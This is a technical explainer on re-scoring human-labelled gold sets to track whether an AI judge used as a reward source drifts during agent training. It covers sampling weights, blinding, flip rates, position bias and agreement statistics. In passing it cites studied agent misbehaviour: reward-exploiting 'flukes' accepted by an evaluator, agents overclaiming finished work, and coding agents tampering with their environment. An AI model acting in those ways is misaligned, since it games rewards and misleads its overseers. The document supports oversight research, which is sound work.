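# Re-scoring human-labelled gold sets to track an AI judge during agent training

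## AI judges as a source of reward, and the human labels that check them

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces an output, an outside process assigns it a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded kinds of output more likely. A few lines of code can compute the reward when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program comes with tests. Nobody can write such code to score how helpful an explanation is or how thorough a piece of research is, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, which reads the output along with written instructions and returns a verdict. The model being trained is called the agent, or the policy in many papers.

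The judge's verdict stands in for a person's opinion, and people read very few of the verdicts in a long training run. If the judge drifts away from human opinion, the agent keeps learning from its rewards anyway. One way to detect this drift is to keep a gold set, which is a collection of cases that people have already judged and that are kept out of training. Some papers call it an anchor set. Re-scoring means having the current judge score these cases again at every iteration, or round of training, and tracking how often it agrees with the human labels.

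### The training loop

Each training iteration starts with a batch of tasks, and the agent produces several outputs for each one. An output may be a single answer or the whole sequence of searches, clicks and tool calls the agent used to attempt the task. The judge receives the outputs with a prompt describing what to look for, and returns a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two outputs. The training code converts these judgments into rewards and updates the agent's weights to make the better-scoring outputs more likely. The next iteration starts with a slightly different agent, which produces slightly different outputs.

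The judge's prompt often contains a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum, $r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s(c_k,x,y)$, where $x$ is the task, $y$ the output, $c_k$ one criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the judge's score on that criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) includes a small training run with a rubric reward. The run used 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, and its judge was gemini-3-flash-preview, which Google hosts. Fifty training steps cost about twelve dollars in judge calls. In *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to use software tools, the judge answers yes, partial or no, and training counts a "partial" as a "no".

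Most work with rubrics keeps the judge fixed throughout training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that researchers treat the judge as an implementation detail, usually a single model. Other designs update the judge as well as the agent. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does so because a frozen judge can only push the agent toward preferences the judge already has. Once the agent satisfies every distinction the judge can draw, further training yields no signal. *J-Zero* trains its judge at the end of each iteration on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. For example, an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single pass. No person labels these pairs, so nothing in the procedure itself keeps the updated judge in agreement with human opinion.

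The agent and the judge can also be the same model. According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the model answers general prompts and then, as critic, ranks the answers two at a time against rubrics, while training keeps refining the critic on tasks whose results code can verify. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-rewarding training, in which each newly trained agent scores the outputs for the next iteration. The critic in *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, is a copy of the agent's own weights. One of the comparison methods in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) instead uses a frozen copy of the model from which training started, so the agent and the judge are identical only at the start.

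AI judges make mistakes from the start. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models on rubrics for research and coding agents and found substantial noise in their verdicts on fine-grained criteria. The effect of such mistakes depends on their pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions from memory or to abstain. An agent rewarded for one wrong answer memorised it for that question only, but when a judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the error spread to new questions of that kind. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the agent it trained abstained on 98% of new questions about them. The agent's overall accuracy and its abstention rate did not reveal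 the loss.

### Gold set, re-scoring and agreement

Some notation will make the check precise. Write $\pi_t$ for the agent and $J_t$ for the judge at iteration $t$, with $t=0$ for the state before training. The gold set $G$ holds $n$ cases. Each case consists of the material that the judge reads, $x_i$, and a stored human label, $h_i$. Re-scoring at iteration $t$ means running $J_t$ on all $n$ cases and computing the agreement

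$$A_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J_t(x_i)=h_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if verdict and label coincide and 0 if they differ.

If the labels are verdicts on single outputs, such as success or failure, $A_t$ is the raw agreement, the share of cases where the judge's verdict matches the human label. If each case is a task with two responses and the label names the better one, $A_t$ is the pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that the judge orders as the human did. A judge that scores responses one at a time can tie them by giving both the same number, and *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that some set-ups permit "tie" or "unclear" as a verdict. Whoever runs the check has to decide in advance whether a tie counts as a miss, counts as half a hit or is excluded, and keep to that decision, because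 changing the rule between iterations would by itself change $A_t$.

Papers commonly check a judge against human labels at a single point in time. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) compares its judge with human verdicts on 296 recorded attempts at phone tasks before turning to training, and reports 90% accuracy on the English tasks and 89% on the Chinese ones. The judge in *ParaAgent* matched human labels on 89% of 100 trajectories for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. Figures like these are values of $A_0$. Re-scoring adds $A_1$, $A_2$ and so on, to show how they differ from $A_0$.

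Most of what follows concerns a fixed set, whose cases never change. A refreshed set also includes newly labelled outputs from the current agent. *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models for physical reasoning tasks, does something close to this. Its evaluation set for the judge keeps earlier cases and grows from round to round, and human experts calibrate the scores.

### Three ways to lose agreement

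Agreement between judge and humans can fall because training changes the judge's weights, because somebody changes its prompt or the model version behind an interface, or because the judge stays the same while the cases it receives change. Re-scoring a fixed gold set detects changes in weights, prompt and version, but not changes in the cases. In the formula for $A_t$, the cases $x_i$ and the labels $h_i$ are constants and the agent $\pi_t$ does not appear, so only $J_t$ can vary. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds a monitoring method on this asymmetry. The method can tell a worse product from a changed judge because changes in the product cannot affect the judge's scores on a frozen set with human labels.

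The judge's weights change by design when it trains alongside the agent, as in *J-Zero* and *Kimi K2*, or when the current agent does the judging. Developers intend these updates to improve the judge, but an update that makes it more accurate on one kind of case can make it less accurate on another, so they need to test it at every iteration to know whether it has improved.

A judge's prompt or version can change during any run, even if the developers believe the judge is fixed. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a deliberate case, in which an automated procedure compares the verdicts of a judge of code changes with stored labels and then rewrites the judge's prompt at each iteration. Wording alone can have a very large effect. Yuan and colleagues tried two prompts on the same model, both with a five-point scale, and measured a pairwise accuracy of 65.1% with one and 26.6% with the other. (Guessing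 would order about half the pairs correctly, so the lower figure probably reflects many ties.) Li had one judge rescore about 1,500 summaries with a stricter prompt. The mean overall score fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 26% of the summaries kept exactly the same score.

The provider of a hosted judge may change the model. Guo (2026) points out in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, an audit of language models as reviewers of conference papers, that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Given the same prompt and the same sample of about two dozen submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 placed 82% on the accept side and Claude Opus 5.5 placed 12% there. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, swapped adjacent versions of three open-weight models on a frozen pool of research proposals and found that the newer version was not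 consistently harsher. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on specially constructed cases, but much less clearly so on the wider pool. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, yet it wrote a specific, sensible rationale for each one, so a developer who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. Knowing that a model is newer is not enough to predict the direction or kind of change, so someone has to measure it on labelled cases.

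A judge can become less accurate without changing if the cases it scores change. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a simulated moon lander was supposed to land on the left, and the judge picked the left landing in 98% of the calibration pairs. Early in training, however, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and the judge's agreement with the correct labels during training was only 0.60 to 0.69. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) define "judge drift" as a fixed judge losing agreement under a changing stream of cases, whereas Li uses the term for a change in the judge itself. A fixed gold set would catch a change in the judge but miss a loss of agreement caused by changing cases.

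### A small example

Suppose a team has 200 labelled pairs. Before training, the judge orders 164 of them as the human annotators did, so its agreement is $A_0=164/200=0.82$. At iteration 3, the team runs the current judge on the same pairs and it matches the annotators on 156, so $A_3=0.78$. Agreement has dropped by four percentage points, or eight pairs, and the team has to decide whether to stop the run.

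That depends first on whether the drop is real. Eight pairs is a net figure that different histories can produce. The judge at iteration 3 may have lost eight pairs that it used to get right and gained none, or lost twenty and gained twelve. The flip rate, the share of cases on which two versions of the judge give different verdicts, is 4% in the first history and 16% in the second, while $A_0$ and $A_3$ are the same in both. The first history is stronger evidence of a real drop, because coin tosses often split as unevenly as twenty to twelve but rarely eight to nothing. Some verdicts also flip when nothing has changed, because language models usually sample their answers with some randomness. When Guo ran four reviewing models a second time on the same two dozen or so papers, between one and five papers switched between accept and reject.

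Even a real drop in pairwise accuracy may be the wrong thing to track, because the measure weighs all pairs equally. The eight lost pairs could be scattered across the set of 200, or they could be eight of the ten pairs that concern one kind of task, and the average would be the same. Yue and Vance's findings about errors on whole categories suggest that the concentrated loss is more likely to carry over to the agent. The form of the verdict also matters. Guo found that two versions of Claude Opus ranked 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. That change would look modest in a measure based on rankings and drastic in one based on accept-or-reject verdicts. Which measure a team should prefer depends on how the judge's output enters the reward. A higher score on a fixed set also does not guarantee better training.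 *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) includes an experiment with successive checkpoints of one judge, in which the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the strongest agent.

An agreement of 0.82 means that the judge is wrong on almost one case in five only if every stored label is right, and people disagree about many of the things that judges score. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) had three annotators and a judge rate 150 responses for harm. On an agreement scale that runs up to 1, the judge reached 0.786 with the annotators, who reached 0.807 among themselves. Conference reviewing is far noisier. Across more than 36,000 submissions, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. Kleinkop and colleagues advise comparing a judge's agreement with the agreement between annotators wherever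 that figure exists. If a second person labelled the team's 200 pairs and matched the stored labels on 170, then the judge's original 164 matches would be close to human performance, and some of its 36 misses would probably be errors in the labels.

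## Building a gold set and re-scoring it

A fall in agreement can be attributed to the judge only if the rest of the check has stayed the same, so most of the procedure consists of settling the rest before training starts. A team draws cases, has people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, stores every label and freezes the set. At each iteration, the team re-scores the frozen cases with the settings used in training and logs each verdict.

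### Drawing the cases

The cases should resemble the outputs that the judge will score in training, and the simplest way to get them is to sample the agent's recorded outputs at random. Random sampling works badly when one verdict is rare. If the judge rejects 5% of attempts, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten rejections, too few to tell whether the judge rejects the right attempts. The team can avoid this problem with a stratified sample, which means dividing the recorded outputs into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each.

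*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stratified its human-labelled sample by the judge's verdict. Its system produces training data for agents that operate desktop software. The judge, GPT-5.4, reads the task, a record of the actions and up to 15 screenshots, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Attempts that score at least 0.75 are accepted and become fine-tuning examples. For each of 16 applications, the team drew 30 accepted and 30 rejected attempts, 480 of each in total, and three annotators labelled them as full success, partial success or failure. They labelled 475 of the accepted attempts and 25 of the rejected ones as full successes.

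An even split between accepted and rejected attempts is artificial, so Shi and colleagues reweighted each application's results by the share of its attempts that the judge accepts. This changed agreement only slightly, from 96.9% (930 out of 960) to 97.0%, because the judge accepts close to half of attempts in every application (46% to 59%). The reweighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

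Reweighting matters far more in *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose agents learn by revising an external memory while their weights stay fixed. Its judge reads attempts at web tasks that an official evaluator has already accepted, and labels each one a genuine success or a fluke. In one fluke, the agent looked at a list of projects and stopped without answering, and the evaluator accepted the empty answer because the reference answer was "N/A". Song and colleagues drew 20 attempts of each kind from each of five websites, and two annotators agreed on 195 of the 200. With the five disagreements and one inconclusive case dropped, the judge matched the human label on 183 of 194 attempts, or 94.3%, with a kappa of 0.89.

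Song and colleagues state that these figures describe the stratified sample. In the full pool of 7,937 accepted attempts, the judge had flagged only 412 as flukes. Weighting each website's results by its counts in that pool raises raw agreement to about 97% and lowers kappa to about 0.75. The judge caught 86 of the 89 flukes in the sample, but the weighted estimate is that it catches only two thirds of flukes. All three misses came from the large unflagged group, where each sampled attempt represents 43 others on one website and 100 on another. Because the estimate depends on only three misses, the true share could be well above or below two thirds.

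*Darwin Mobile Agent* did not stratify its gold set. It took its labelled attempts, 147 in English and 149 in Chinese, from an existing benchmark, SPA-Bench. This is convenient, but the benchmark then determines the mix of successes and failures, which may differ from the mix the agent produces in training.

Of these three judges, only the one in *Darwin Mobile Agent* supplies a reinforcement learning reward. The other two filter fine-tuning data and decide what enters the agent's memory. Each paper compares its judge with human judgments once, and none tracks that agreement during training.

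### Keeping the original weights

A team can re-score a stratified set with a later judge, provided that it keeps the weights from the original draw. Suppose stratum $s$ held $N_s$ outputs and the team drew $n_s$ of them. Each drawn case then stands for $w_i=N_s/n_s$ outputs, and the weighted agreement at iteration $t$ is

$$A_t=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[J_t(x_i)=h_i\right]}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

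Each case's weight depends on how the case was selected for the set. If the first judge's verdicts defined the strata, those strata still apply when a later judge scores the cases.

An invented example shows what goes wrong otherwise. A pool holds 10,000 attempts, and the first judge, $J_0$, flags 500 as flukes. The team labels 100 flagged attempts, each with a weight of 5, and 100 unflagged attempts, each with a weight of 95. People confirm 90 of the 100 flags and find that two of the 100 unflagged attempts are flukes. Some iterations later, the judge has dropped all ten false flags but now flags five genuine successes that $J_0$ did not flag.

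| Weights used | Agreement of the first judge | Agreement of the later judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Recomputed from each judge's own verdicts | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Original sampling weights | 97.6% | 93.4% |

The last row is the only correct one, and the only one that shows a decline. The later judge makes five new errors among the 200 cases, and each represents 95 attempts in the pool, or 475 in total. Its 90 correct flags represent only 450 attempts, so more than half of its flags in the pool are wrong. Recomputing the weights hides this because it treats the later judge's 95 flags in the gold set as a random sample of all its flags. Since 90 of the 95 are correct, the judge then appears very reliable.

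Because the weights are unequal, a single unflagged case in this example moves $A_t$ by almost a full percentage point, so one unstable verdict can look like a trend. Drawing more cases from the large stratum reduces the problem.

### Labelling and freezing

Shi and colleagues hid the judge's score from their annotators. Blinding matters even more for a set that a team will re-score. An annotator who can see the verdict may follow it when unsure. This biases the labels toward the first judge, so any later judge would appear to have drifted. The team should also shuffle the strata together so that annotators can't guess the verdict from a case's place in the queue.

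Each annotator's label should be stored as given, at the finest grade the annotator used. *CUA-Universe* uses three grades, and its judge and annotators agree on 97% of the 960 sampled attempts when only full successes count as positive. Agreement would fall to 55% if partial successes also counted, because 431 of the 480 rejected attempts were at least partly successful. The stricter definition suits Shi and colleagues, who set the threshold to screen out partial work. If a team's purpose changed halfway through a run, it could recompute its figures from graded labels, but not from a stored yes or no.

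A file that holds only the majority label also hides the cases on which people disagreed. All six attempts that Song and colleagues dropped were ones that the judge had flagged as flukes. Depending on how many of the six the judge got right, its agreement on the full 200 would lie anywhere between 91.5% and 94.5%. With every label on file, a team can compute agreement with and without such cases. (Whether to pay for several labels per case or for more cases is a separate question of budget.)

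Freezing means saving the exact material that the judge reads, including the chosen screenshots, the action log and any reference answer. The judge's prompt is not frozen, because it is part of $J_t$ and the check should catch changes to it. The gold set must stay out of the agent's training tasks, the judge's training data and any worked examples in the judge's prompt.

The gold set also must not be used to choose the judge. *Darwin Mobile Agent* compared nine judge configurations on its 296 attempts and reported the best scores from those same attempts. The top configuration's lead is partly luck with those particular cases, so its score is too high, and a later judge of equal quality would seem worse. Choosing the prompt or checkpoint on separate labelled cases avoids this.

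### Running the judge as training runs it

The judge scored on the gold set should match the one that produces the reward in prompt, model version, temperature, reasoning budget, acceptance threshold and the rule for extracting the verdict from the text, because small differences can matter. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked two judges for free-text verdicts and could not extract one from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. With a very small reasoning budget, the model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space without stating a verdict. Requiring a fixed format with a verdict field removed nearly all of these failures. If the training code gives such answers a reward of zero but the re-scoring script skips them, the judge will look more accurate than it is in training.

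The log should record which model version produced each verdict. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) called one judge by a name that always points to the latest release, and did not log the version behind it. A separate test that day logged a single version throughout, but a team could not rely on that over weeks of training. Providers also withdraw old versions. An older Gemini model was withdrawn during Ayyagari's study, which ruled out a planned comparison. If that happened to a team's first judge, the team could no longer run it, and the verdicts logged at iteration 0 would be the only record of it.

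For the same reason, logging $A_t$ alone is not enough. If the team also logs the judge's verdict on each case, it can compare iterations case by case and count how many verdicts changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

### How often a judge contradicts itself

Setting a judge's temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely word each time instead of drawing one at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older, small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. At the default temperature, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature zero, this fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

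Ayyagari ran four stronger judges ten times on each comparison, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. The flip rate between two runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but a likely one is that hosted models process many requests together, which slightly changes the rounding.

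Recent judges appear to give fairly stable verdicts on agents' work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had admitted leaving a review unfinished, scoring each of 774 runs eight times on identical input. All eight verdicts matched on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The judge in *Hippo* repeated its label on 24 of 25 attempts. But in a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one language-model judge repeated its verdict on only 71 of 82 cases.

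The contradictions cluster on close cases. On comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed between runs, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested a judge that returns probabilities, and its verdict changed only on cases where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A gold set full of close cases will therefore give a noisier $A_t$ than a set of clear ones, even with the same judge.

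The size of this noise follows from the flip rate. Let $p_i$ be the probability that one verdict on case $i$ matches the label. With two possible verdicts and equal weights, the judge's randomness gives $A_t$ a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. Two runs disagree on case $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, and the average of that over the set is the flip rate $f$. The variance is therefore $f/2n$. If the team runs the judge $K$ times on every case and averages the matches, the standard deviation becomes

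$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{f}{2nK}}.$$

With 200 cases and a flip rate of 5%, run-to-run variation gives the score a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points with one run and 0.5 with five. The difference in score between two iterations has a standard deviation of 1.6 points with one run each and 0.7 with five. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. More runs don't reduce the uncertainty from having a limited number of cases.

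If the agent's reward comes from a single verdict, the average share of matches estimates how often that reward agrees with people. A majority vote of five verdicts instead measures a steadier judge than the one used in training. In Yagubyan's data, one verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for a vote of three and 95% for a vote of eleven. The check should use voting only if training does, and the same applies to temperature zero.

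A judge that gives the same rating every time may still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models rate each response three times. Llama-3-8B gave identical ratings for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but Llama's ratings correlated less well with human ratings than Qwen's did.

### Order effects and ties

A judge that compares two responses can favour one because of its position, and repeating the comparison in the same order will not reveal this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It was above 0.10 for both Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though their repeated verdicts were almost perfectly consistent.

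Running the judge on both orders separates its preference for a response from its preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) does this for verdicts on a five-step scale, from $+2$ for "A much better" to $-2$ for "B much better". If $q$ is the judge's preference for a response and $b$ is its preference for the first position, the verdict is $q+b$ when that response comes first and $-q+b$ when it comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is $q$, and half their sum is $b$. For example, if the judge rates a response slightly better when it comes first ($+1$) and tied when it comes second ($0$), then $q=0.5$ and $b=0.5$. The calculation assumes the five steps are evenly spaced.

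With plain A-or-B verdicts, it is harder to interpret a judge naming different winners in the two orders. A judge that has a real preference and picks the preferred response with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order, will name different winners with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never above one half. A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability $q$ will do so with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is never below one half. A rate above one half is therefore a sign of position bias, but a lower rate could come from noise or a milder bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found two of its judges, a Llama and a Qwen model, in that ambiguous range.

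Counting every contradiction between the two verdicts as a tie can discard a lot of information. *WARP* (2026), which used this rule on five judges, reports tie rates from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 71% for DeepSeek v3.2. Keeping only the pairs with consistent verdicts is worse for tracking, because the remaining pairs would differ from one iteration's judge to the next, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ would no longer cover the same cases.

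It is safest to score each pair in both response orders and average the two scores, so that a pair counts 0, one half or 1. A judge that always picks the first response then gets exactly 50%. This average is also the expected agreement if training presents pairs in random order. If training always puts a reference answer first, the re-scoring should put it first too.

The log should store ties as ties so that the team can apply its chosen rule afterwards, because published rules differ. Ayyagari counts a tie as half a win when computing a model's win rate, but counts a change from a win to a tie as a full flip. Norman and colleagues leave out pairs that people labelled as ties.

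### The whole procedure

The pseudocode below is for pairs in random order. For single outputs, the loop over orders disappears.

```
BUILD THE SET (once, before training)
  pool = recorded outputs like those the judge will score
  for each stratum s, e.g. application and first verdict:
      draw n_s of its N_s cases at random
      store the weight w_i = N_s / n_s with each case
  for each case i, in shuffled order:
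      save x_i, the exact material the judge reads
      collect labels from people who cannot see any verdict
      store every label; derive h_i by a rule fixed in advance
  keep the set out of agent training, judge training
      and the choice of judge

RE-SCORE (at t = 0 and at every later iteration t)
  for each case i, both orders, K repeats:
      v = verdict of J_t on x_i, with the training settings
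      log t, i, order, repeat, v, model version
      (log ties and unreadable answers as such)
  m_i = average credit of v against h_i, under the fixed tie rule
  A_t = sum(w_i * m_i) / sum(w_i)
  compare each m_i with its value at t = 0
```

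## Measuring agreement between judge and humans

A re-scoring run logs a verdict or a score for every case, and the team has to condense that log into a number it can track across iterations. The choice of number matters because raw agreement can stay flat while kappa, computed from the same logs, falls to zero.

Every measure of agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts uses four counts. Among $n$ cases, let $a$ be the number that judge and human both pass and $d$ the number that both fail. Let $b$ be the number that only the judge passes (false passes) and $c$ the number that only the human passes (false fails). In a stratified set, each case adds its original sampling weight, rather than 1, to its count.

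### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is $p_o=(a+d)/n$. It does not separate false passes from false fails, and it can be high even if the judge's verdicts do not depend on the cases. If the judge and annotators each pass 90% of cases independently, they will still agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of them.

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that unrelated verdicts would produce. If the judge passes a share $p_J$ of the cases and the annotators a share $p_H$, then

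$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=p_J\,p_H+(1-p_J)(1-p_H).$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than unrelated verdicts would give, and a negative value means less than that.

Kappa depends heavily on the base rate. For example, a judge that is right on 90% of successes and 90% of failures has 90% raw agreement at any base rate, but its kappa varies. If 500 of 1,000 cases are successes, the judge passes 450 successes and 50 failures, so $p_J=0.5$, $p_e=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.4/0.5=0.80$. If 900 are successes, it passes 810 successes and 10 failures, so $p_J=0.82$, $p_e=0.756$ and $\kappa=0.144/0.244=0.59$. If 990 are successes, kappa is 0.14.

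Kappa can therefore fall as the agent improves, even if the judge has not changed. If a team labels fresh outputs at every iteration while the agent's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, this judge's kappa will fall from 0.80 to 0.59. This cannot happen on a fixed set, because the human labels stay the same and so does the base rate. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how large the effect can be with clinical data. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, nearly always on "yes", and kappa was 0.18. With the same 53 agreements split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa was 0.77.

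Raw agreement stays put in the worked example only because the judge is equally accurate on both classes. A lenient judge might be right on 95% of successes but only 60% of failures. As the agent's success rate goes from 50% to 90%, that judge's raw agreement climbs from 77.5% to 91.5%, simply because the agent now produces more of the cases that the judge gets right. (Its kappa hardly moves, from 0.55 to 0.54.)

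Scott's pi has the same form as kappa but uses the average pass rate $\bar p=(p_J+p_H)/2$ for both raters, so $p_e=\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2$. This chance term exceeds Cohen's by $(p_J-p_H)^2/2$. For a given raw agreement and average pass rate, kappa is therefore slightly higher for a judge whose pass rate differs from the annotators' than for one whose pass rate matches. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves this result. Scott's pi avoids the problem, which is a small advantage when checking whether a judge is growing more lenient.

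Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement. It divides the raters' actual rate of disagreement by the rate that chance alone would produce, and subtracts the result from 1. Alpha pools both raters' labels to compute chance, so for two raters and complete labels it equals Scott's pi plus a small-sample correction of $(1-\pi)/2n$, where $\pi$ is the value of Scott's pi and $n$ is the number of cases. With 200 cases, alpha and pi are practically identical. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, mistakenly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this setting, but kappa doesn't pool the labels. Alpha is worth the extra effort when some annotators skipped cases or the labels are ordered grades.

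### The dispute over kappa

Critics regard kappa's low values under skewed labels as a defect. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, kappa's correction assumes that raters always guess, which is not how they behave. If two raters pass most cases because most deserve to pass, kappa treats their agreement on those cases as chance rather than skill.

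*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) defends kappa. If two raters each mark 10% of cases as failures, they can disagree on at most 20% of all cases, so 80% is the lowest agreement possible. A useful measure should reveal that, and kappa does so with a value of −0.11.

In the worked example, the judge's fail verdicts also become less reliable as kappa falls. With 500 successes in 1,000 cases, the judge issues 500 fail verdicts, of which 450 are right. With 900 successes, it issues 180, of which only 90 are right. The share of fail verdicts that are right drops from 90% to 50%, even though the judge is no worse at telling successes from failures.

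Low kappa values for rare classes are sometimes dismissed too quickly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares a Gemini-3-Flash judge with human annotators on whether coding agents overstepped their boundaries. Kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading, but −0.01 for tampering with the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values to the rarity of such violations, since raw agreement was high. Rarity does make kappa unstable, but kappa is negative only when $ad<bc$. If one agreement count is large and disagreements are few, the other agreement count must be zero. On that description, the judge and the annotators never flagged the same violation in either category. There may have been too few violations to say much about the judge, but the high raw agreement is not evidence that it can find them.

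The best-known replacement for kappa is AC1, from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Gwet starts from the idea that raters guess on only some of the cases. The more evenly their verdicts split between pass and fail, the more guessing there has probably been, so he estimates the probability that at least one rater guessed as $4\bar p(1-\bar p)$. A guess leads to agreement half the time, which gives

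$$\mathrm{AC1}=\frac{p_o-p_\gamma}{1-p_\gamma},\qquad p_\gamma=2\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

For $K$ categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance term as $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, where $\bar p_k$ is the average share of cases put in category $k$.

Gwet motivates AC1 with an example of 125 cases in which both raters said "positive" 118 times and differed on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94%, but Scott's pi is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Whether pi's negative value is a paradox depends on what the statistic is used for. The raters agreed on almost every case, but they never agreed that a case was negative. If "negative" meant an attempt to cheat, and one rater were the judge and the other a human, AC1 would be 0.94 even though the judge caught none of the attempts the human labelled.

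Vach and Gerke point out that $p_\gamma$ is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same pass rate would disagree. At a fixed raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the base rate moves away from one half, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In their worst-case example, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They also warn against applying kappa's usual labels, from "slight" to "almost perfect", to AC1 values.

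Skewed labels have led papers to choose different agreement measures. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure, while *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa instead of the common F1 score.

### Balanced accuracy

Another option is to measure the judge on each class separately. Sensitivity is the share of successes that the judge passes, $a/(a+c)$, and specificity is the share of failures that it fails, $d/(b+d)$. Balanced accuracy is their average. Youden's $J$ carries the same information and equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Neither balanced accuracy nor $J$ depends on the base rate as long as the judge's accuracy within each class stays the same.

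Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for judges used to compare models. They argue that if a share $x$ of a model's outputs are successes, the judge passes a share $\text{sensitivity}\cdot x+(1-\text{specificity})(1-x)$, so any rise in $x$ raises the judge's pass rate by $J$ times as much. The same holds for a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, where $J$ is the average difference in reward between a successful attempt and a failed one. If $J=0$, the agent learns nothing about success from the reward.

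Kappa can be written in terms of $J$ and the base rate $p_H$:

$$\kappa=\frac{2J\,p_H(1-p_H)}{p_J(1-p_H)+p_H(1-p_J)}.$$

A team with a refreshed set can use this to calculate what kappa would have been at the original base rate, and so remove the effect of the agent's improvement.

The table applies five measures to the 90%-accurate judge and to one that has collapsed into passing everything.

| Judge and cases | Raw agreement | Kappa | Scott's pi | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
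|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of each class; 50% of cases succeed | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Same judge; 90% of cases succeed | 90% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 90% |
| Passes everything; 90% of cases succeed | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 50% |

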